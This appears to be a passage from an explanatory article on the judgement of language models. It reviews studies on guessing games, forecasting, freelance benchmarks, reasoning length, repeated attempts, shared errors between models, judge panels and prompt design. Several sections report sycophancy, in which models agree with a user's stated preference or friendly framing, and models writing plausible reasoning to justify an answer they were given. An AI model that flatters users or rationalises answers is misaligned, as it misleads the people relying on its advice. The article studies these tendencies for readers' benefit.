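All three models are now old. Chen, one of the researchers, says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that biases persist in newer models, sometimes in different forms, but gives no figures. For a problem like this one, a company can let the model read the order book and leave the calculation to ordinary software. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes a design in which the model estimates demand and a standard formula sets the order. On a recent benchmark with more than 1,000 inventory scenarios, models combined with standard methods did better than either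 alone, according to *OptiRepair* (2026).

### Guessing what other people will guess

Models seem to reason better than people in another classic experiment. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and the target 33. Players who expect this will pick 33, which lowers the target to 22, and so on. If everyone carries the reasoning to its end, they all pick 0.

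*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues put 16 versions of the game to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the two-thirds version, people's guesses averaged 36.73, which is less than one step of this reasoning. The models' averages ranged from 2.80 (about seven steps) to 22.24 (about two steps). The models raised their guesses when the target depended on the highest number instead of the average.

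A lower guess isn't necessarily better, though. In a large group of people who average 36.73, the target is about 24.5. A guess of 22.24 would come very close, while 2.80 would be further away than the average human guess. Zero, the textbook answer, is right only if the other players also know it or work it out. Because a sound guess depends on who is playing, *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses records of real people's games, so that researchers can score a model against the numbers its opponents actually chose.

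With only two players, 0 is a safe choice because the lower number always wins. If the picks are 40 and 60, the average is 50 and the target is 33.3, which is closer to 40. The models again guessed low, but the researchers found no case in which a model's written reasoning explained why 0 can't lose.

In both experiments, the models favoured an answer that looks reasonable if the details are ignored. In one, they favoured the average order, which lost money when costs were high. In the other, they favoured a very low number, which wins only against certain opponents. Neither experiment shows that models are generally better or worse than people at business decisions.

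### Predicting real events

Forecasting is a stronger test because nobody knows the answers in advance. The forecaster gives a probability, and months later the event has either happened or not. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 projection that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

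AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a search for recent information.

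The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. It also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions with known results are short-term.

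Questions from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, have a different problem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each one, so they can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. But a system's forecasts can be useful even if they don't beat the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than market prices on a harder set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

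Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the outdated baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions, without showing the bots the professionals' forecasts. In the table, a score of zero would mean the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The earlier figures appear in *AI forecasting in 2026*.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
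|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

After a year with no clear progress, the bots almost caught up with the professionals. The professionals still did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. Nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot. These bots used models from 2025 or early 2026, so the best systems at the end of the year may well be ahead of the professionals.

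This is the best evidence so far that models can exercise judgement about an uncertain future, because the events are new, the relevant facts are scattered and an answer that merely sounds right gets no credit. It is consistent with the view of Felin and Holweg, who accept that AI can predict but doubt that prediction is enough.

A forecast is also only one part of a decision. Suppose the directors considering expansion into a neighbouring country learn that there is a 30% chance of a new tariff. They expect to gain 5 million without the tariff and lose 4 million with it, for an average gain of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.3 million. A company with large reserves should probably go ahead, but one that couldn't survive a loss of 4 million might be right to stay at home. Someone also had to think of asking about the tariff, whereas the organisers of a forecasting tournament supply the questions.

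### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, 2025) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of results that evaluators judge at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

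That is a very large change in 13 months, and better recall of familiar answers probably doesn't explain it. A freelancer has to interpret the client's instructions, choose between acceptable designs and notice when the parts don't fit together. A model that matches a professional on two projects in five has some of the judgement the work requires, though on the other three the client would still have been better off with the professional.

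But the client has already decided what to buy, so the index doesn't test whether a different project would have been more useful, or whether the instructions left out a fact that should have changed them. If the road-salt company ordered a brochure for its premium salt, an agent could get full marks for producing one as good as a designer's, even though the councils still couldn't pay extra for the salt.

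## Do longer reasoning, repeated attempts or a second model help?

Someone who doubts a model's answer can let the model reason for longer, ask the same question several times or have another model check the result. All three take more computing time and help only if the extra work doesn't repeat the original mistake.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning before answering partly protects a model against a bad first impression. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested this by adding a misleading hint, such as "The correct answer seems to be B", to multiple-choice maths problems. The hint cut a small model's accuracy from 50% to 5% when it had to answer at once, but only from 76% to 62% when it could reason first.

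Models can also stick to a first answer despite evidence against it. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that normally hold but that a new fact can overturn, such as the conclusion that a bird flies, which fails if the bird is a penguin. When the new fact changed the right answer, GPT-5.1 kept its original prediction 43% of the time, compared with 2% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Models may even use reasoning to justify an answer they already have. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) found that models given an answer often wrote plausible reasoning to support it. Telling them the answer improved their accuracy almost twice as much as showing them a worked solution with the answer masked.

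In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found models reasoning their way back to a familiar answer. They took well-known maths problems, hid one number in each and supplied the original answer instead. For example, if the original problem is to find the cost of 12 apples at 3 each, the reversed problem is to find how many apples at 3 each cost 36 in total. A model that still answers 36 shows *answer anchoring*, which means giving the original answer after the question has changed.

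In one reversed problem, the right answer was −1 and the original answer was 20. The model correctly calculated that 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative. It next wrote 100 − |−1| = 20, although the left side equals 99, and gave 20 as its answer.

Such answers were rare. Across 20 open models, 0.2% to 5.7% of replies matched the original answer, depending on the problem set, and most of those didn't contain faulty arithmetic like this. The rates were lowest on the newest problems, which suggests that the models partly remembered the older ones. But a reversed problem also includes the original answer as a given, so a model may just be copying a prominent number.

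Long reasoning can fail even when no familiar answer interferes, because each step is another chance to slip. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with puzzles that ask for a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. Their error model for GPT-4o amounts to

P(no mistake in m moves) ≈ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005 · m(m + 1))

which gives 77% for 10 moves, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. Across 12 models, accuracy was 17–42% with written reasoning and 76–94% when the models could use software tools. Guo and colleagues limit the claim to tasks where every step must be exactly right, so it says little about advice. It does support leaving long calculations to ordinary software, as in the inventory experiments.

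### How wording triggers a style of reasoning

How much a model reasons may depend more on wording than on what the question needs. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on the output of two larger ones. One larger model went straight to the answer, while the other stopped to check its work. In the small models, the first word of the reasoning largely determined which style followed.

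When one model was asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, it worked straight through the sum and answered 116. When the researchers made its reasoning begin with "Okay", it checked its steps and reached the right answer, 146. On an easy question, the same word led to a wrong answer. A model whose reasoning began with "The" correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece, but with "Okay" it wrote several paragraphs of doubts and settled on Thessaloniki.

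The sum is an example of under-thinking and the capital is an example of over-thinking. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, so these examples show how such errors can happen, but not how often the strongest models make them. The altered riddles show a similar problem in larger models. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the form of a riddle triggers inventive reasoning even when the riddle doesn't require it.

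Extra reasoning can also change how a model reads the question. A person who says "some boys play" usually means that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker meant and varied how much the models reasoned before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the everyday reading of "some" or "or" less common. GPT-5 chose the everyday reading of "some" 21 percentage points less often at high than at minimal reasoning effort, though DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction.

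The amount of thinking mattered too. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often with a limit of 128 tokens, and 22 points less often with a limit of 1,024. When the researchers cut its reasoning short at different stages, it tended to choose the everyday reading if stopped early and reject it if stopped later.

This could matter in business. A manager who writes that "some suppliers have agreed" is probably warning that others haven't, and a model that takes the words literally may miss the warning. But thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on one test of understanding indirect answers by 17.5 points. Hidden constraints also have to be inferred from context, so longer reasoning should help with them more often than it hurts. On Tang's brainteasers, thinking mode raised overall scores by about three points.

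### Right once or right every time

When a model attempts a question k times, researchers can count the question as solved if at least one attempt is right, which shows what the model is capable of, or only if all k are right, which shows whether someone can rely on it.

If c of n recorded attempts were right and we pick k of them at random, then

P(at least one is right) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

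P(all are right) = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Say a model answers a question six times and gets it right five times, so its single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers. Every choice contains at least three right answers, so the chance of at least one is 100%. Only five choices leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that all four are right is 5/15, or 33%.

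The 100% figure is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempts, as mathematicians can with a proof checker. A company that uses a model to answer the same kind of question every day needs the model to be right every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google used both measures on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, and 58% of the questions include an image. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

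The strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in all. If one of a family's 24 recorded answers is wrong, the family scores 33% instead of 100%.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Single try | At least one of 4 | All 4 | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
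| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but more than 29 on the strictest score. Part of that gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

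On average, about half of the models' shortfall on the strictest score came from questions they got wrong all six times, and half from questions they got right only sometimes. Repeating a question can reveal an unstable answer, but an answer that is wrong every time will look reliable.

Longer reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The table shows the strictest score at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

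| Model | Maths and symbols: low effort | Highest effort | Vision: low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

Across all 18 models, the highest reasoning effort added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction but only 1.9 on counting objects. This is probably because a model can recheck the steps of a calculation, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning starts from the same misreading. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model missed what had changed and solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise.

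These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions. Progress has also been fast. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strictest measure, and its successor scored 24 points higher.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four raters solved. The best models score higher than that on a single try. Nobody measured how often people answer every variant correctly, but someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each of four questions would get all four right only 68% of the time.

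### When a majority vote helps

A common way to use repeated attempts is to take the most frequent answer. If each attempt has probability p of being right, and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, then a majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
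| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |

Voting over repeated attempts favors the answer the model already tends to give. This removes occasional slips when that answer is right, but if the model usually gives the familiar answer to an altered problem, voting discards the few attempts that accounted for the change. A right answer that appears 30% of the time can still win if the wrong attempts are spread over many different answers, but when a question has one tempting wrong answer, the wrong attempts tend to agree on it. In Opper's car-wash test, 33 of 53 models never gave the right answer in ten tries, so voting over those tries could not have selected it.

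Agreement between attempts is an uncertain sign of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition maths problems, with 50 attempts at a time. In one set of results on the science questions, agreement was high in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those.

Training can make repeated attempts less useful. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle that begins with a choice between two paths, only one of which leads to the solution. The training examples showed the right path without explaining the choice. As training went on, single-try accuracy rose, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts eventually fell. The models had come to assign a very high probability to their first step, even when it was wrong. When each example included a one-sentence reason for the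 choice, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on nearly every problem. In a separate test on school maths, forcing the attempts to begin with different words restored some of the variety lost in training.

### Errors that models share

A different model should be a better check than another attempt by the same one, provided that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

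Newer models share mistakes too. In one family of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced 11.

To see why this matters, imagine two reviewers who check 1,000 false claims. One wrongly accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

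p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the reviewers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only 5 false claims get past both reviewers. If the better reviewer's 50 mistakes are all among the other's 100, then 50 get past both, and the weaker reviewer has added nothing.

Real pairs fall in between. In one test of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With the error rates above, about 29 false claims would get past two reviewers from the same family, and about 22 would get past two from different families. Choosing a reviewer from another developer would help a little, but a more accurate reviewer could easily help more. In the experiments, however, mixing families made almost no difference to how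 often both models accepted a false claim.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. It presents both models with a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, the contradictions expose those 6 errors. The check misses the other 4 because, without an answer key, it can't distinguish answers that are consistently wrong from answers that are right.

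Advice may also reinforce a model's mistakes. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that receives advice is more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it already leaned towards it. Of two advisers with the same error rate, the one whose mistakes resemble the model's own misleads it more.

Evidence from a judgement task is more limited. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from a human rating correlated with each other at about 0.65, though errors in the human rating could explain part of this correlation because they would shift every model's deviation in the same direction. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms chose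 at random. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit, but anyone the models all underrated had little chance of getting an interview at another firm.

### Panels, judges and debate

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. But a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

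*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that if every model is wrong on a fraction β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of them. On a set of competition maths problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, so the highest accuracy such a method could reach was 94.8%.

Getting close to the ceiling is also difficult. On an easier mixture of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and none closed much of that gap. Combining models did help when they were about equally accurate and failed on different questions.

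Companies and researchers also use models as judges to mark answers or choose between them. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave weaker models too much credit, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. A judge also marks down a better model on questions that the judge itself gets wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

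k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%.

Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, at 90.9%, so full agreement is some evidence that a verdict is correct, but much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o.

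In a debate, models defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. Chen's ceiling also applies here if the verdict has to be one of the debaters' original answers. A debate could exceed that ceiling if the argument leads to a new answer, and it could help the judge choose better if it reveals a fact the judge can check.

If a company's directors forget to mention that the bank won't extend the company's credit, every model that reads their brief will lack that information, whoever developed the model. A second model will be more useful if it can read the loan agreement and the accounts, not just the first model's memo.

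## What can better prompting change?

The directors could tell the model about the bank's refusal in one sentence, so improving the prompt takes much less work than adding a second model. Users can supply missing facts, have the model state the aim and constraints before it answers, ask for several answers, or ask for the case against one. Some also give the model an expert role or hint at the answer they want, and these additions change the reply too.

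### Two experiments with the car wash

Jo put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six different prompts, 20 times each.

| Added to the question | Answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An expert role | 0% |
| Role and personal facts | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and personal facts | 95% |
| All of these and some background on the trip | 100% |

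STAR stands for situation, task, action and result, a structure that job candidates use to prepare for interviews. Here the model had to fill in all four before giving advice. The personal facts included the user's location, the model of the car and the fact that it was in the driveway.

With 20 trials, a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate between about 62% and 97%, and a score of 30% with one between about 12% and 54%. Those ranges don't overlap, so the structure helped this model more than the facts. Adding the facts to the structure changed only two answers, which could easily be chance. The role made the model take about 60% longer to reply but never changed its advice.

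Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. If the model writes that the task is to get the car to the car wash, the rest of its answer depends on that statement. The stated task was about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. The personal facts also mentioned the car, but nothing made the model use them before it chose.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the same structure on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a ten-line prompt, the structure scored 100% over 20 trials and again over another 100. In the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, it scored 0% with one candidate's profile and 30% with another's, over 20 trials each.

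Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, reached the point that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. This illustrates Jo's explanation well, but Jo didn't test the long prompt without its answer-first instructions. The prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. Any of these instructions could have caused the drop.

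Each study used one question and one Claude model. The second study also didn't test the bare question, so some of its 100% result may be due to the newer model rather than the prompt's structure.

### Do the same instructions work on other questions?

A prompt could also succeed on the car-wash question by making the model favour driving in general. Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to check for this, trying three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. The last two are close to STAR's task step.

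Only one of the 12 combinations gave a reliable improvement. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity, the measure of how well its choices follow the constraint, by 0.04. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. When GPT-5.4 listed the conditions first, it did not catch more of the real constraints, but it acted on constraints that were absent about 5 percentage points more often.

These results conflict with Jo's less than they appear to. The four models already identified 87–100% of the constraints that applied, so they had little room to improve, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had missed the car every time. A structure like STAR may help a model that misses the constraint but have no effect, or do slight harm, when a model already identifies it.

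An overall score can hide such harm. On a larger and less carefully matched set of 500 prompts, listing the conditions raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly on all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. But Li and colleagues found that the whole gain came from prompts without a constraint. On prompts with one, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

### Stating the fact and what follows from it

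Someone who knows the constraint can state it in the prompt. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with an irrelevant clause about the couch's grey cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 11 or 12 for two other open models. The remaining models gained at most 7 points, mostly because they had already missed fewer constraints without it. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference.

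Jo's personal facts helped less, perhaps because they included the car's location but not that the car had to be at the car wash. The two studies used different questions and models, so the comparison is loose. Still, spelling out why a fact matters may work better than leaving the model to work it out.

How a prompt presents a fact can also affect how much weight the model gives it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a statement was, then added a sentence that should raise or lower the estimate. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. On average, the estimates moved in the right direction in all 15 set-ups (each a model with particular settings), but in 13 of them they moved 2 to 9 points less when the new sentence began "Someone said that". Some discount for hearsay is reasonable, so a director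 who has the bank's refusal in writing shouldn't describe it as something they heard.

### Expert roles

Telling a model that it is an expert mainly changes how the answer sounds. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested roles on six open models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short role description and to 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, roles raised scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding and maths. One small model, asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, correctly answered 35/36. Given the role of a maths expert, it counted nine of the 36 outcomes as below 3, when only one is.

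In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5. Telling the model to answer as a general expert raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. On questions that asked for advice, the overall score rose by only 0.01, or by 0.03 when software picked a more specific role.

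The scoring model may have given higher scores to specialist vocabulary, so some of the extra depth may be only surface plausibility. All the models in these two experiments are small or old by late-2026 standards, and stronger ones may lose less accuracy.

A role can matter more when it sets the tone of the conversation. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model that addressed the user as a casual friend agreed with 93% of the opinions in one set of topics, whichever side the user took. Agreement fell to 5% with no role and 2% with an expert role, so nearly all of the drop came from removing the friendly role.

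### Questions that suggest their own answer

A user's phrasing can also invite agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as a cat's name, and half were more serious, such as a job offer. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each decision so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how often the models agreed.

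| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names given | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

On average, a confident "right?" made models less likely to agree, and the drop tended to be largest in newer models. But other wordings made these same models more likely to agree. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often when the user ended with "right?" and 14 points more often when the user ended with "maybe?". Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh concludes that models have learned to resist a particular wording, not leading questions in general.

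A "maybe?" question is partly a different question, since either name might be the better one. A forced yes or no also leaves out any reasons a model would give in a full reply. But a difference in the question can't explain the "settled" result, because there the question stayed the same.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to favour answers that please the user. They found that models were more sycophantic when people made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased as people sounded surer. They also found that turning the statement into a question before the model answered worked more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. Since each study found different wordings that sway models, it is safest to leave one's preference out of the prompt.

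### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues designed a prompt called *verbalized sampling* to counter mode collapse. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. Because the request is for a range of jokes, the typical reply is a range rather than the single most typical joke. The user can also get rarer answers by asking for ones that each have a probability below 10%.

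Asking for a list of replies with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, and larger models benefited more. Human raters scored the variety of jokes, on a scale from 1 to 4, at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For jokes, then, asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain. For poems, the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so adding probabilities made more difference than asking for a list.

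Those probabilities may reflect how common an answer is, so it would be a mistake to read them as chances of being right. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the names of US states, Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Similarly, a model that answered the car-wash question with "walk, 90%" might be fairly estimating how often people advise walking short distances. Asking for several answers may not help either, since five different answers can all miss the same constraint.

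Zhang and colleagues tried the method on stories, simulated conversations, factual lists and invented maths problems, but not on advice about decisions, and later tests on such advice seem scarce. Jhang's experiment comes closest, although it concerns probability estimates. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But in most set-ups the estimates also moved less in response to new evidence, by up to 13.7 points. Nobody had established how far the estimates should move, so the smaller shift could be either a loss or sensible caution.

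### Arguing the other side

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested whether considering the opposite view protects a model against hints. They added a remark for or against an answer to the same question and calculated

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | hint towards it) / P(answer | hint away from it)]

A score of 0 means the hint made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave an answer ten times as often when the hint favoured it. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.64 on debate questions, so it gave the favoured answer about four times as often.

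An instruction not to be sycophantic helped some of the six models and made others worse. A longer prompt worked better. It told the model to write down, before its final answer, what the user's remark implied, what its answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and what its answer would be without either remark. With this prompt, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.06 under the most confident hints, and most of the other models also scored close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user's view, overcorrected to −0.37. It gave an answer less than half as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it.

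The longer prompt also contained ten worked examples and room to reason, whereas the simple instruction allowed only a one-word reply. Considering the opposite may therefore explain only part of the improvement. Debate questions also have no agreed answer, and a model whose answers are unaffected by hints can still be wrong.

In a premortem, planners imagine that a project has failed and ask what went wrong. Li and colleagues tested a loosely related instruction, which told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then acted on absent constraints 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Selectivity changed by 0.07 or less in the other three models. This is weak evidence against premortems, because they leave the cause of failure open, but it shows that a model can start treating an imagined problem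 as real.

### From a bare prompt to a better one

The road-salt company has 1.2 million to invest, and one of its directors writes:

> I've settled on a premium salt that does less damage to cars. Is it the best use of our 1.2 million?

Nearly all of Parikh's models agreed more often after an opening like this. A better version leaves out the preference and names the alternatives:

> We make road salt and have 1.2 million to invest. Should we develop a less corrosive salt, build a new unloading dock or keep the cash?

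The model still knows nothing about the customers. It may well recommend the premium salt, since models favoured differentiation in the "trendslop" trials however the researchers worded the question. The director therefore adds the facts:

> Town councils buy our salt. They must accept the lowest bid that meets their specification, which doesn't mention corrosion, so they can't pay extra for a better product. We sell 200,000 tonnes a year at 50 a tonne, and each tonne costs us 46. The new salt would add 3 to that cost. The dock would save 3 but use up the whole 1.2 million.

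The clause about not paying extra does the same job as Li and colleagues' clause about the heavy couch. What the prompt still lacks is anything the director has forgotten or doesn't know, such as a competitor's plan to build the same dock. The model could also overlook the purchasing rule despite having read it, so the next addition concerns the order of the answer:

> First state what the investment has to achieve and what each option needs in order to work. Mark anything you are assuming. Give your recommendation last.

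Jo's first experiment supports stating the task early, and the second gives some reason to put the recommendation last. The paired scenarios suggest that the model may now invent requirements. Marking assumptions is an untested precaution, but it gives the directors something to check. They can also change the councils' specification in the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes.

> Before you recommend anything, list five different uses for the money, including unusual ones, and say when each would be the best choice.

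The evidence for this step comes mainly from creative writing. The request doesn't ask for probabilities because they might only show how common each idea is. The list might include an idea nobody had considered, such as sharing a competitor's dock, but all five ideas could still assume a normal winter.

> Make the strongest case against each option, including the one you prefer. Then tell us which missing facts would change your recommendation.

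Bhalla and Gligorić's results give some support for considering both sides. Treating every option the same way should make the model less likely to find reasons against only one. It may still exaggerate a risk, so the directors have to judge how serious each one is. None of these experiments tested the request for missing facts. That request could be the most useful line in the prompt if it leads the model to ask how the company would get through two mild winters, because someone might mention the bank only in reply to that question.

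The finished prompt leaves out an expert role, which would be more likely to add jargon than to improve the decision. It contains several instructions, and an instruction that works alone can fail when combined with others, as Jo's interview prompt shows. The directors could send the steps as separate messages, or first test the whole prompt on a past decision where they know which fact should have settled it.

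## Why do people accept wrong answers from a model?

Even a well-prompted model is sometimes wrong, and the harm then depends on whether the reader notices. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking *automation bias*, a term they used well before people began taking advice from language models. Researchers have recently run experiments to find out what causes this bias when the machine is a language model.

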